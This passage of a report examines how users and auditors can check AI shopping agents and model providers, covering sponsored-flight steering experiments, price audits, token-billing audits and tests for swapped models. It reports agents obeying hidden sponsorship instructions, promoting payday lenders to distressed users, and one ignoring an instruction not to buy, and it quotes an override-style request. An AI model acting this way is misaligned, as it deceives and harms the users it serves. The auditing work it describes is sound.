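There is less evidence about what firms really do. Pouryousef and colleagues found signs of advertising on 579 of the 101,363 tool servers they could query, or 0.57%. The count is a minimum, because they couldn't inspect another 159,724 servers that require a login. They know of only one audit of advertising in a deployed chatbot, which found that ChatGPT shows advertisements separately below its answers. That audit is evidence about visible advertisements, so it doesn't rule out a hidden instruction.

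Some invented numbers show how much this gap matters to Ana. Suppose that an agent with a sponsorship instruction books an overpriced sponsored flight 60% of the time, and that an honest agent books the same flight 10% of the time by mistake. If one operator in ten uses such an instruction, an overpriced booking means a 40% chance that hers does:

*(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.40*

If only one operator in a hundred uses such an instruction, the chance is about 6%. Laboratory experiments can estimate the 60% and the 10%, but they can't show how many operators use such instructions or whether hers does.

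## Checks that users can run themselves

Even without seeing the system prompt, Ana can ask for the answer in a form that makes it harder to steer her, limit what the agent spends, and compare its choice with what other sites and agents offer and what other shoppers see. The table lists five checks, with rough guesses at what each would cost her for the Lisbon flight.

| Check | Claims it tests | Cost to Ana | Main gap |
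|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral comparison table | Part of 4 | 2 minutes | Options the agent never retrieved |
| Spending cap and approval | 6 | 2 minutes | Poor choices under the cap |
| Price at the airline and on a comparison site | Part of 4 and 5 | 12 minutes | Prices tailored to her |
| Second agent from another firm | Part of 2 and 4 | 5 minutes and $3 | Errors and sponsors that both agents share |
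| Same request from another account | Part of 4 and 5 | 10 minutes | Prices that few shoppers see |

None of them tests claim 1 (the token count) or claim 3 (the model used).

### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues also ran their version of the sponsored-flight experiment with a short request added to the user's message. They tested four requests, each no longer than 30 tokens. The table shows how often the models then recommended the sponsored flight.

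| Added request | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser, not the booking site's | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Put all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

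With the table request, IBM's granite-4.0-micro recommended the sponsored flight most often, at 8%. The OpenAI models never recommended it in 200 runs, though by the rule of three (3/*n*) the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Asking the model to change roles was unreliable. Google's gemma-4-E4B-it recommended the sponsored flight 46% of the time with that request and 45% without it.

The table may not account for the whole effect, because the same request also includes a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule alone brought the open-weight models down to 2.4%. It left GPT-4o at 13%, compared with zero when the request also included a table, so the table probably helps. The experiment didn't test the table without the rule. The rule suits a test in which the flights differ mainly in price, but Ana also cares about the bag and the arrival time, so she would have to say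 what counts as acceptable.

A table also lets Ana choose for herself, which protects her from some unintentional mistakes by the agent. Allouah and colleagues found that when one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. In a table, Ana would see the lower price at a glance.

When an AI agent compares options in a table, the user should choose the columns herself. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes SABRE, a reservation system that American Airlines owned and US travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. American's staff noticed that travel agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen. The staff could move American's flights up by choosing ranking criteria that matched those flights' distinctive features, such as nonstop service or particular connecting airports. The list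 could favor American even if every fare and departure time in it was correct. An AI agent could get a similar effect from a table that has a column for legroom but none for baggage fees.

### What a table can't show

A table contains only the options that the agent retrieved. Maier and colleagues put both flights in the user's message, so they didn't test whether a model would hide one. Ana's agent does its own search. If its booking site doesn't carry the $540 flight, the agent can accurately list all 38 flights it found, and the table won't show that a 39th exists. Ana could ask which sites the agent searched. She would have to trust its answer, but it would help her decide which other sites to check.

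Maier and colleagues also describe a case that they think user requests can't fix. A system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high cost, and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 runs, and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. The researchers didn't test their four requests in this case. They argue that a person in such trouble is in no position to compare offers. Even if she did ask for a table, the table might only compare payday lenders, when her best option may be to borrow from none of them.

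The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers counted keywords, so a reply that warned against payday loans would also count as promotion. They read 30 replies and concluded that such cases inflate the rates by less than 2%. But 30 replies are too few to support that figure. Even if none contained a warning, the true share of warnings could be about 10%.

### Caps and approval

A spending cap limits the damage if claim 6 is false. Ana could give the agent a prepaid card with $700 on it and require it to show her the flight and wait for her approval before paying. The card would stop the agent from spending more than the balance, however it understood her instructions. A budget in those instructions is a weaker safeguard because it works only if the agent obeys it. The newest models in Allouah and colleagues' mock store almost always kept to a stated budget, but they chose from a single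 page of eight products. The agent in the earlier shirt example ignored a plain instruction not to buy.

The $700 cap wouldn't block a steered booking at $612, so it doesn't test the choice of flight. Ana could also cap the token charges at $5, which would limit her losses from a false bill but wouldn't show whether the bill was right.

Approval is more useful because it lets her run the other checks while she can still refuse. If she finds the $540 flight after the agent has paid, she has to ask for a refund. A signed authorisation could later prove what she approved. However, approval protects her very little if she gives it out of habit.

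### Looking up the price

Before approving, Ana can look up the same flight on the airline's website and on one comparison site. A lower price at the airline suggests somebody in between has added a charge.

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform, acknowledged copying the retailer Target's public prices and adding an amount for its own operating and technology costs. Instacart acknowledged this after researchers asked Target about its prices on the platform and Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart. A shopper could have found the extra charge without help by comparing prices on the two sites.

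The comparison site helps Ana check claim 4 because it may list the $540 flight that the agent left out. SABRE's bias came to light in a similar way, when travel agents and rival airlines noticed that the first flight on the screen was often an American Airlines flight that took much longer and cost more than others. Neither site helps if the airline tailors its price to Ana, since she may see the same inflated price everywhere.

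### Asking a second agent

A second agent from a different operator has no reason to follow the first operator's rule about partner airlines, but it offers less protection against an airline that pays every operator. Ana should also choose an agent that runs on another provider's model, since two operators may rent the same model.

Models from different firms share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if different firms had built them.

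*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger pattern on legal questions, where the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Asking more agents and taking the majority answer can therefore be less accurate than asking one good agent.

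Disagreement between agents is more useful to Ana than agreement. At least one of the models had the right answer to 98.4% of the legal questions, but the vote couldn't identify it. If two agents give Ana different flights, she can look at both and see which suits her. The difference doesn't show that either agent has steered her, because unsteered models also differ. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a Fitbit Inspire from eight fitness watches 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it from the same eight about 25% of the time. All three models favoured products in the top row of the page, so a shop that sells those positions could influence both of Ana's agents.

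Ana should give the second agent her original request rather than ask it to grade the first agent's choice. Kim and colleagues found that a model overrates the answers of less accurate models because it accepts mistakes it would have made itself. The effect was often stronger when both models came from the same firm.

She can also use the second agent's bill to roughly test claim 2. If the second agent does the same search with 60,000 tokens, she has reason to ask why the first needed 300,000. But models vary in how much they write, so a difference of 20% or 30% would mean little.

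### When checking is worth the time

Suppose Ana values her time at $30 an hour. The 12 minutes she spends looking up the price then cost her $6. Suppose also that when a better flight exists, it saves her $72 and she finds it 80% of the time. If *q* is the chance that the agent has missed such a flight, the check pays when

*q × 0.8 × $72 > $6*

This is true when *q* is above about 10%. On a $30 shirt, where a better offer might save her $4, the check would save only $3.20 on average even if the agent always missed the better offer, so it would not be worth $6.

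Running several checks can use up most of what Ana gains by delegating. Finding the flight herself would take an hour and cost her $30. Using the agent costs $3 in tokens and perhaps five minutes of instructions, so it saves her $24.50. All five checks would take 31 minutes and another $3 in tokens, or $18.50 in total, which leaves her with $6. To be confident that no better flight exists, she would have to repeat the whole search, which would leave her $5.50 worse off than if she had not used the agent.

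Some of an agent's claims are much easier to check than others. A user can confirm that a flight is nonstop and includes a bag by reading one page, but to confirm that it is the best available, she has to search the market. An agent's work is therefore easiest to verify when the user already knows which product she wants and the agent only has to buy it.

If Ana uses the same agent often, she can check a few purchases and use the results to decide whether to keep it. Suppose she makes 100 purchases a year. There is an 80% chance that the operator is honest, and a 20% chance that it steers her in half of her purchases, at a cost of $10 each time. Checking one purchase costs $6 and always exposes steering before she pays, and she then switches to an honest agent. If she checks her first *k* purchases, her expected cost for the year in dollars is

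*0.8 × 6k + 0.2 × [12 × (1 − 0.5ᵏ) + 0.5ᵏ × 5 × (100 − k)]*

The first term is the cost of checking an honest operator. The brackets contain the cost of checking a dishonest operator until the user catches it, and her losses if all *k* checks happen to come up clean.

| Purchases checked | Expected cost for the year |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 1 | $56 |
| 2 | $36 |
| 4 | $27 |
| 10 | $50 |
| 100 | $482 |

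Four checks are best in this example, although no single check pays for itself. One check saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × $10 = $1 on the purchase it covers. The rest of its value comes from moving her later purchases away from a dishonest operator. An operator that expected her to check only at the start could behave well for the first few weeks, so she should save some checks for unpredictable times later in the year. She doesn't need to know whether a bad choice was steering or incompetence, since she would want to leave either way.

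Checking is no longer worth Ana's time if steering is rare. If the dishonest operator steers only 1% of purchases, her expected loss for the year is $2, less than the cost of one check. But an operator that did this to a million customers like her would cost them $10 million a year, so somebody has a reason to look for it on behalf of all of them.

### One friend is a small sample

Ana can test for a personal price by asking a friend to request the same flight from another account at the same moment. If the friend gets a lower quote, claim 5 is false. An identical quote is much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

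Prices from Instacart show why. In a test at a Safeway supermarket in Seattle, 8% of shoppers saw a box of crackers at $3.99, another 8% saw it at $4.31, 22% at $4.69 and 62% at $4.89, as Groundwork Collaborative reports. With those shares, the chance that two random shoppers see the same price is

*0.08² + 0.08² + 0.22² + 0.62² ≈ 0.45*

So comparing prices with one friend would miss the differences almost half the time. A shopper who saw $4.89 would need to ask seven others for a 95% chance of finding anyone with a lower price, and 36 for the same chance of finding someone who saw $3.99.

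Comparing two price quotes also can't show why they differ. The platform might set prices by location or past purchases, or it might assign them at random. Telling which is true requires quotes from many shoppers whose circumstances are known. Detecting steering based on users' wealth takes many users too, because the answers given to one rich user and one poor user could differ by chance.

### Sock puppets and crowds

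Sandvig and colleagues describe two ways to collect this evidence. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers write programs that pose as users, usually through false accounts. To test Ana's travel firm, they could create 200 accounts that make the same request, make half of them appear wealthy, and compare the flights and prices each half is offered. Because the researchers control every detail of the accounts, they can attribute a consistent difference to the one thing they varied.

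The method has legal risks, since it deceives the platform and often breaks its terms of service. Sandvig and colleagues wrote in 2014 that it might also violate a US law against unauthorised computer access. A platform could consent to the audit, but it would then know that an audit was coming.

In a crowdsourced audit, paid participants or volunteers make the requests and send in the results. The researchers have less control, and they may have to pay hundreds of people. But Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising design, partly because a human visitor is much less likely to break the law or the platform's terms. They found it absurd that researchers may pay a person to make requests that a program is not allowed to make.

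Both designs are older than AI shopping agents. Mikians and colleagues used sock puppets in 2012 and a crowd in 2013 to look for online price discrimination, according to a *list of algorithm audits*. Travellers have also pooled evidence informally on a site called BiddingForTravel, where they reported their bids for hotel rooms on Priceline and whether Priceline had accepted them. They came to suspect from these reports that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was false, which none of them could have found from their own bids alone.

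### The Instacart price test

The crackers example comes from a crowdsourced audit that Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union ran in September 2025. They held five sessions, each covering one Safeway or Target store. Participants added the same 18 to 20 products to their Instacart carts at the same time and sent in screenshots without buying anything. Most joined by video call, while one group met in a conference room. Participants chose in-store pickup or gave the store's address so that delivery wouldn't affect the prices.

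Of the 437 people who sent in data, only 193 supplied complete and correct screenshots. Others left out products or showed the wrong product size or store.

Instacart showed more than one price for 74% of the products, and as many as five for some. When a product's prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Totals for the same basket differed by about 7%. In Seattle, for example, one basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

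The comparison also revealed differences in advertised discounts that a single shopper would have had no reason to suspect. At one Washington store, all participants saw ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart expects such a family to spend. The estimate appears to compare a family that always gets the highest prices with one that always gets the lowest, so most families would probably lose less.

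Instacart replied that the tests were short and random and involved only 10 retail partners. It denied using personal data to set the prices, and said that retailers control their own prices and that most customers see the standard one. The audit partly supports the denial about personal data, because the researchers found no significant link between prices and participants' age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart. But with about 40 usable participants per store, they could have missed small effects. The claim that retailers control their prices doesn't hold for Target, whose prices Instacart had copied and raised. The motive matters little to Ana, because she loses the same amount whether an overcharge is random or targeted.

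The organisations published their findings on 9 December 2025. Eight days later, Reuters reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. On 22 December, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests and that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. Newsmax's *N.Y. AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Price Test Info* (2026) reports that in January 2026 New York's attorney general, citing a state law on disclosing personalised prices, demanded to know how Instacart had chosen customers for the tests.

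Instacart told Consumer Reports that it still lets retailers and brands test different discounts on different customers. Two families could therefore pay different amounts for the same basket, so a new audit would have to compare totals after discounts. AI agents could make such an audit easier. If each volunteer's agent requested the same basket at the same minute and saved the page, the organisers might avoid many of the errors that lost them more than half of their submissions. But a seller that recognised the agents could show them different prices from the ones people see.

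## Audits of token bills and of which model was served

The checks Ana can run herself don't test whether the provider really processed 300,000 tokens (claim 1) or ran the model named on her bill (claim 3). Researchers have designed statistical audits for both claims, but most require things Ana doesn't have, such as hundreds of calls to the bare model, a trusted copy to compare it with, or data only the provider holds. Her travel firm could run some of these audits, and an auditor with legal powers could run more.

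### One text, several token counts

The same text can have several token counts. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question with the word "Damascus". The model's vocabulary contains both long and short pieces, so it can build the word from two tokens (*Dam* and *ascus*) or from four (*Da*, *ma*, *s* and *cus*). If the model used two and the provider reports four, the user pays double for the same word. She can't prove that the provider lied, because the model could have written the word either way.

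The four-token version is very unlikely, though, so a provider that had to publish the model's probabilities would have to pick plausible-looking splits. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that no efficient method can be expected to find the longest plausible split, but in their experiments, a quick approximate search brought in more extra revenue than it cost to run.

### Tokens the user never sees

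Hidden reasoning gives a provider much more room to overcharge. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows a call to a reasoning model that used 2,624 hidden tokens to produce an answer of 326. At Ana's rate of $10 per million, the call costs:

- hidden reasoning: 2,624 × $0.00001 = $0.02624
- visible answer: 326 × $0.00001 = $0.00326
- total: $0.0295, of which 89% is for text that the user can't read

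If the provider added 500 nonexistent tokens to the reasoning count, the bill would rise by half a cent, or 17%, and nothing on the user's screen would change. To overcharge by the same amount on the visible answer, it would have to report 826 tokens for a text of 326, and anyone who counted the tokens would notice the discrepancy.

Sun and colleagues describe how agent services could add other hidden charges by splitting a task into needlessly small model calls, having their agents send each other long messages, or calling tools that the task doesn't require. A provider could also report calls that never took place.

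### A running test for inflated counts

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents an audit to detect whether a provider misreports how an answer was split into tokens, when the auditor can read the answer's text. The auditor sends prompts to the provider and receives each answer with its reported tokens. She also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which are how likely the model is to write each possible token at each point. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model, but for a closed model the provider or a regulator has to give her access.

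For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model uses on average when it writes exactly that text. Suppose that a model about to name the city starts with *Dam* 60% of the time and with *Da* 20% of the time, and otherwise writes something else. After *Dam*, it continues with *ascus* 90% of the time. After *Da*, it finishes the word with the other three pieces only 1% of the time. The model then writes "Damascus" in two tokens with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and in four with probability 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. The average length, given that it wrote the word, is

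*(0.54 × 2 + 0.002 × 4) / (0.54 + 0.002) ≈ 2.007*

A long answer has far too many possible splits to list, so the auditor samples them. She makes the model write the same text again several times and blocks every token that would lead to a different text. This produces too many rare splits. In the example, the model would start with *Da* in a quarter of the attempts and then have to finish the word that way, which gives an average of 2.5 tokens. She corrects for this by weighting each attempt by its probability without the blocking, divided by its probability with it. The weight is 0.72 for a two-token attempt and 0.008 for a four-token one, which brings the average back to 2.007. (A further adjustment removes the small bias that comes from using only a few attempts.)

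The evidence from each answer, *E*, is the reported number of tokens minus this estimate. The auditor keeps a running score *M*, which starts at 1, and after each answer she updates it:

*new M = old M × (1 + λE)*

She accuses the provider if *M* ever exceeds 20. The constant λ controls how much each answer changes *M*, and must be small enough that *M* never becomes negative.

The score works like a gambler's money. The auditor starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the provider will report too many tokens. If the provider is honest, the bets are fair because its reports match the estimate on average. A gambler who makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. So an auditor who makes an accusation only when the score reaches 20 will accuse an honest provider at most 5% of the time, even if she checks the score after every answer and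 continues for as long as she likes.

If the provider cheats, *M* grows. In the experiments, λ was 0.07 for a small Llama model. If a provider adds one token to every answer and the estimates contain no noise, *M* passes 20 after 45 answers, since 1.07⁴⁵ ≈ 21. With three extra tokens per answer, it passes 20 after 16 answers. One extra token in a 300-token answer overcharges the user by a third of one percent, so the test can detect very small frauds if they happen consistently.

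Artola Velasco and colleagues tested this audit on simulated providers serving three small open-weight models. They audited each honest provider 150 times, checking up to 100 answers each time, and never accused one. They detected the dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers. They have not tested the audit on a commercial provider, and their mathematical guarantee of detection assumes that the provider cheats in the same way throughout.

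The auditor can also use answers and token reports that customers saved before the audit, since a provider that becomes honest when the audit begins can't change them.

### Auditing reasoning that nobody may read

The running test needs the text, so it can't check hidden reasoning unless the provider lets the auditor read it. Providers have commercial reasons to refuse, since competitors could use the reasoning to train their own models. Two proposed audits are designed to check the length of the reasoning without revealing it.

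*CoIn* (2025) makes the provider commit to its reasoning. The steps are roughly these:

1. The provider turns each hidden token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It computes a hash of each entry, which is a short code that changes if the entry changes. It then hashes the hashes in groups until a single code is left, and hands over that code.
3. The auditor asks for a few entries. The provider reveals them, along with the hashes that link them to the final code. An entry that the provider altered after handing over the code won't fit.
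4. A small neural network scores how closely the revealed entries relate to one another and to the final answer. Low scores suggest filler.

The other method, PALACE, predicts how many reasoning tokens a call used. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* describes an auditor who trains a model on examples from the provider, each with a prompt, an answer and the number of reasoning tokens. She then runs the model on new calls and questions any bill that is far from its prediction.

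Reasoning length is hard to predict. Sun and colleagues trained simple neural networks to predict it, using records from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that shows its reasoning. Across four types of task, the predictions were within 25% of the true length in only 20% to 29% of cases. A larger predictor like PALACE's may do better, but the length also varies when the same model gets the same prompt twice. An auditor who wants to avoid false accusations must therefore accept a wide range of counts, and a provider can pad its bills within that range.

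*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the running test, CoIn and PALACE and found that a provider could pass all three while reporting inflated counts. When the provider supplies the evidence, an audit tests only whether that evidence is consistent. A builder's timesheets, for example, can add up to the 40 hours billed even if the builder worked fewer. In CoIn, the provider supplies the reasoning that the auditor counts. In PALACE, it supplies both the training examples and the answer from which the auditor predicts the length of the reasoning.

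Consistency checks can still find honest errors, such as software that counts a call twice, and a commitment stops the provider from changing what it reported during a dispute. But stronger evidence has to come from something the provider doesn't control. Hoque and colleagues suggest hardware attestation, cryptographic proofs, or having a third party rerun the work.

Running the work again is easiest with an open-weight model, because an outside auditor can't get her own copy of a closed one. She gives her copy the same tasks with the same settings and compares the average length of its reasoning with the bills. Suppose the length of the reasoning on a typical task has a standard deviation across runs of half its average, and the provider inflates its counts by 20%. With the same risks of error as in the earlier formula for comparing two rates, she would need 7.85 × 2 × 0.5² / 0.2² ≈ 98 runs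 on each side. For 5% inflation, she would need about 1,570.

### Charging by the character

Another approach is to change the provider's incentives. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that a pricing scheme removes the incentive to misreport how text was split into tokens only if it prices each token in proportion to its number of characters.

Single letters are tokens too, so a provider can bill the same word as different sets of tokens. If "Damascus" cost less as two tokens than as eight single letters, a provider whose model had written the two tokens would gain by reporting the letters. If it cost more, a provider whose model had written it letter by letter would gain by reporting the two tokens. To remove both incentives, every token must cost the same as its letters would cost separately.

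If a provider charges per character instead of per token, the user can check the charge by counting characters. At an average of four characters per token, a price of $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters, and "Damascus" costs $0.00002 however the provider splits it. The provider's costs still depend on the number of tokens, so it would earn less on text that splits into short tokens, which may include long numbers. But it can set the price per character to keep its average profit margin the same.

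This removes the incentive to misreport how visible text is split into tokens. The provider could still invent or pad hidden reasoning, because the user can't count characters she can't see.

### What business customers check

Some large customers have started to watch what their agents spend. Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging*, from September 2026, describes several advertising agencies that use AI agents to plan and buy advertising. Their main problem is waste, although the headline refers to overcharging. The article reports no case in which a provider billed for tokens it hadn't processed.

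The agency Rise has been testing agents that buy advertising for a supermarket chain. It uses a log from the advertising technology firm PubMatic to see what changes an agent made, when and how. The log doesn't show how many tokens a sequence of actions used. Rise's staff estimate costs from token and licence spending, staff time and the share of the campaign budget that went on advertising. A Rise executive calls this "a very rough math equation".

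Other agencies limit spending directly. PMG gives its staff a daily token allowance. Some people at Dept had used 1.5 million tokens in a day, and a central "AI gateway" there now chooses the model for each request. That many tokens would cost $15 at Ana's rate, so the concern is presumably about many employees and more expensive models. Digiday cites the research firm Gartner, which estimates that 60% of organisations using AI will have cost overruns because they don't track usage.

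These measures address claim 2, whether the work was needed. A gateway could also help with claim 1, because every request and answer passes through the customer's own computers. The customer can compare the number of calls on the invoice with its own count, and the charge for visible text with the text it received. Ana's travel firm could do the same. Customers would still have to take the provider's word for the hidden reasoning.

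### Comparing a service with a reference copy

A user can be overcharged even when the token count is accurate, if the provider swaps in a cheaper model than the one the user is paying for. The substitute may be a smaller model or a quantised copy of the same model, which stores each weight with fewer bits (8 or 4 instead of 16, for example) and so takes less memory and often runs faster. The provider may do this to save money or just to cope with heavy demand.

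Users can't reliably check which model they were served by asking it, or by comparing single answers with those of a genuine copy. When Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked models what they were, the models usually gave their family name, such as Gemma, but seldom their size or whether they were quantised. A line in the system prompt could also make them claim to be a different model. Comparing single answers fails because differences in hardware and software are enough to change a few words. Even when the models were set always to choose the most likely token, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy in 100 queries.

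*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a better test, which compares many answers from the service with answers to the same prompts from a reference copy of the model. The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, an answer from the service should be about as similar to a reference answer as two reference answers are to each other.

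Suppose that pairs of reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, pairs of answers from the service also agree at 12, and mixed pairs agree at only 9. The distance between the two sets is

*12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6*

If the service and the reference used the same model, the distance between their answers would be close to 0. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles all the answers together, splits them into two new groups and calculates the distance again. She repeats this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, she concludes that the service and the reference differ.

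In simulations with 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test typically detected quantised or watermarked models 77.4% of the time. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as coming from a particular service. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test detected every swap between models of different families and 75% of swaps between the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

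Gao and colleagues then audited commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Of 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider), 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. With a 5% rate of false alarms, only one or two of 31 honest endpoints would be expected to fail. Each audit cost less than $1. The results are now two years old, so they are weak evidence about the same services today. The 11 endpoints were not necessarily cheating, since a watermark or a badly implemented setting also changes the answers. But some endpoints differed from the published weights by more than a different model would have.

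Published weights make this audit possible because anyone with enough computing power can run Llama and see what its answers should look like. With a closed model, only the provider under suspicion has a genuine copy. Gao and colleagues point out that a tester can still compare a service's answers with its earlier ones. That would show that the model had changed, but not whether it was the right one to begin with.

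### One call per prompt

Gao's test sends the same prompt several times, and a dishonest provider could recognise the repetition and answer with the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this by sending each prompt to the service only once. They use prompts from real conversations, so the audit looks like normal traffic.

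For each prompt, they also collect 100 answers from a reference copy of the model. They score every answer by how high its tokens rank in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, then find where the service's answer ranks among the 100. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank. Over 100 prompts, about 10 answers should fall in the lowest tenth, 10 in the next tenth, and so on. If the ranks bunch up instead, the service is running something different.

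Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from a quantised copy, to imitate a provider that swaps models only some of the time. The table shows how often each test detected the copy, averaged over all shares from 0% to 100%. Both tests had 100 calls to the service.

| Quantised copy | Rank-based test | Model equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
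| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |

Both tests allow a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a detection rate of 5% is no better than accusing providers at random. Most of the 8-bit copies went almost completely undetected.

Zhu and colleagues also tested live services. Both tests almost always found that Llama 3.2 at two hosting firms, Nebius and Novita, differed from the local copy. For Mistral on Hugging Face's service, the model equality test flagged a difference in every trial, but the rank-based test did so in only 19%. The service had been leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position. When the researchers put the space back, the model equality test flagged a difference in only 21% of trials. The first result could therefore have led an auditor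 to wrongly accuse the company of swapping models.

### Why quantised copies are hard to catch

Quantisation rounds a model's weights without retraining it, so the copy's most probable words are mostly the same as the original's. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell original from copy, using 10,000 answers from each version of four models. The classifiers were right between 49% and 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. In earlier work, a classifier of this type had told different models apart about 98% of the time, and different sizes of the same model about 80% of the time.

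Test scores don't separate a model from its 8-bit copy well either. On a general knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. When the copy is that close, the user loses little in quality, and the main harm is paying full price for a model that is cheaper to run. But on a mathematics test, the smaller Llama 3 8B scored 20.4% and its 8-bit copy 15.2%.

A provider can make detection even harder by using the copy for only some requests. The distance in Gao's test is proportional to the square of the share of swapped answers, so if the copy answers 20% of requests, the distance is 0.2² = 4% of what it would be if the copy answered all of them. Cai and colleagues found that at 20%, the test did no better than chance. An auditor with a few hundred answers therefore can't detect the swap, and the provider still gets a fifth of the savings it would get from swapping every answer.

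An auditor has much better evidence when the service returns log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote. These numbers are very sensitive to small changes in the model's weights, though they also vary a little with hardware and software. The auditor still needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison, and the provider can stop returning log probabilities. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed, including Anthropic, returned none, and the others returned them for at most the 20 most likely tokens. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to users can reliably catch a provider determined to deceive them, and consider hardware attestation the most robust alternative.

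### Resellers of closed models

Auditors can check a reseller of a closed model by using the official service as a reference. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini through their own accounts, often in countries where the official service is unavailable, without disclosing how they get it. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of these services, and that 116 of those papers had passed peer review. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17 services.

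Zhang and colleagues tested three of the most popular services, with eight models at each, between September and December 2025. They mainly used LLMmap, a fingerprint test that sends the service a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but much less closely than the official service did.

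They also tried the fingerprint test on their own endpoints, where they knew which model was running. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed swaps 5% of the time. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one mismatch, so chance can't plausibly explain 11. Gao's test, their second check, missed 19% of the swaps.

In six of the 11 mismatches, the answers matched a cheaper or weaker model than the one ordered. For example, one service charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o mini, while its answers matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. In the other five, the answers matched a larger, newer or closely related model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. Customers didn't get what they ordered in those cases either, but the reseller had no obvious way to profit from the swap.

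Zhang and colleagues distinguish divergence from proof that a seller substituted another model. Worse or slower answers show that a service doesn't reproduce the official one, but not why. Because fingerprinting is probabilistic, they call a match with a specific other model evidence consistent with substitution, and they draw no conclusion about the seller's intent.

| Model on sale | Services | Fingerprint matched | Accuracy compared with the official service |
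|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | One | GPT-5 mini | Close on medical and legal questions |
| GPT-4o mini | One | Qwen2.5-7B | Sharp drop in mathematics |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | All three | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% instead of 84% on medical questions |
| GPT-5 | Two | GLM-4-9B | 2 to 8 points lower in mathematics |

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three services but got most of the medical questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. If so, a customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the fraud.

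The GPT-5 fingerprint result may be wrong about GLM-4-9B, because it is hard to see how such a small open-weight model could have come within a few points of GPT-5 in competition mathematics. Either the services sent different questions to different models, or the fingerprint identified the wrong model. Gao's test also found that these answers differed from the official ones, so something was probably wrong with both endpoints, but the evidence doesn't establish that GLM-4-9B was behind them.

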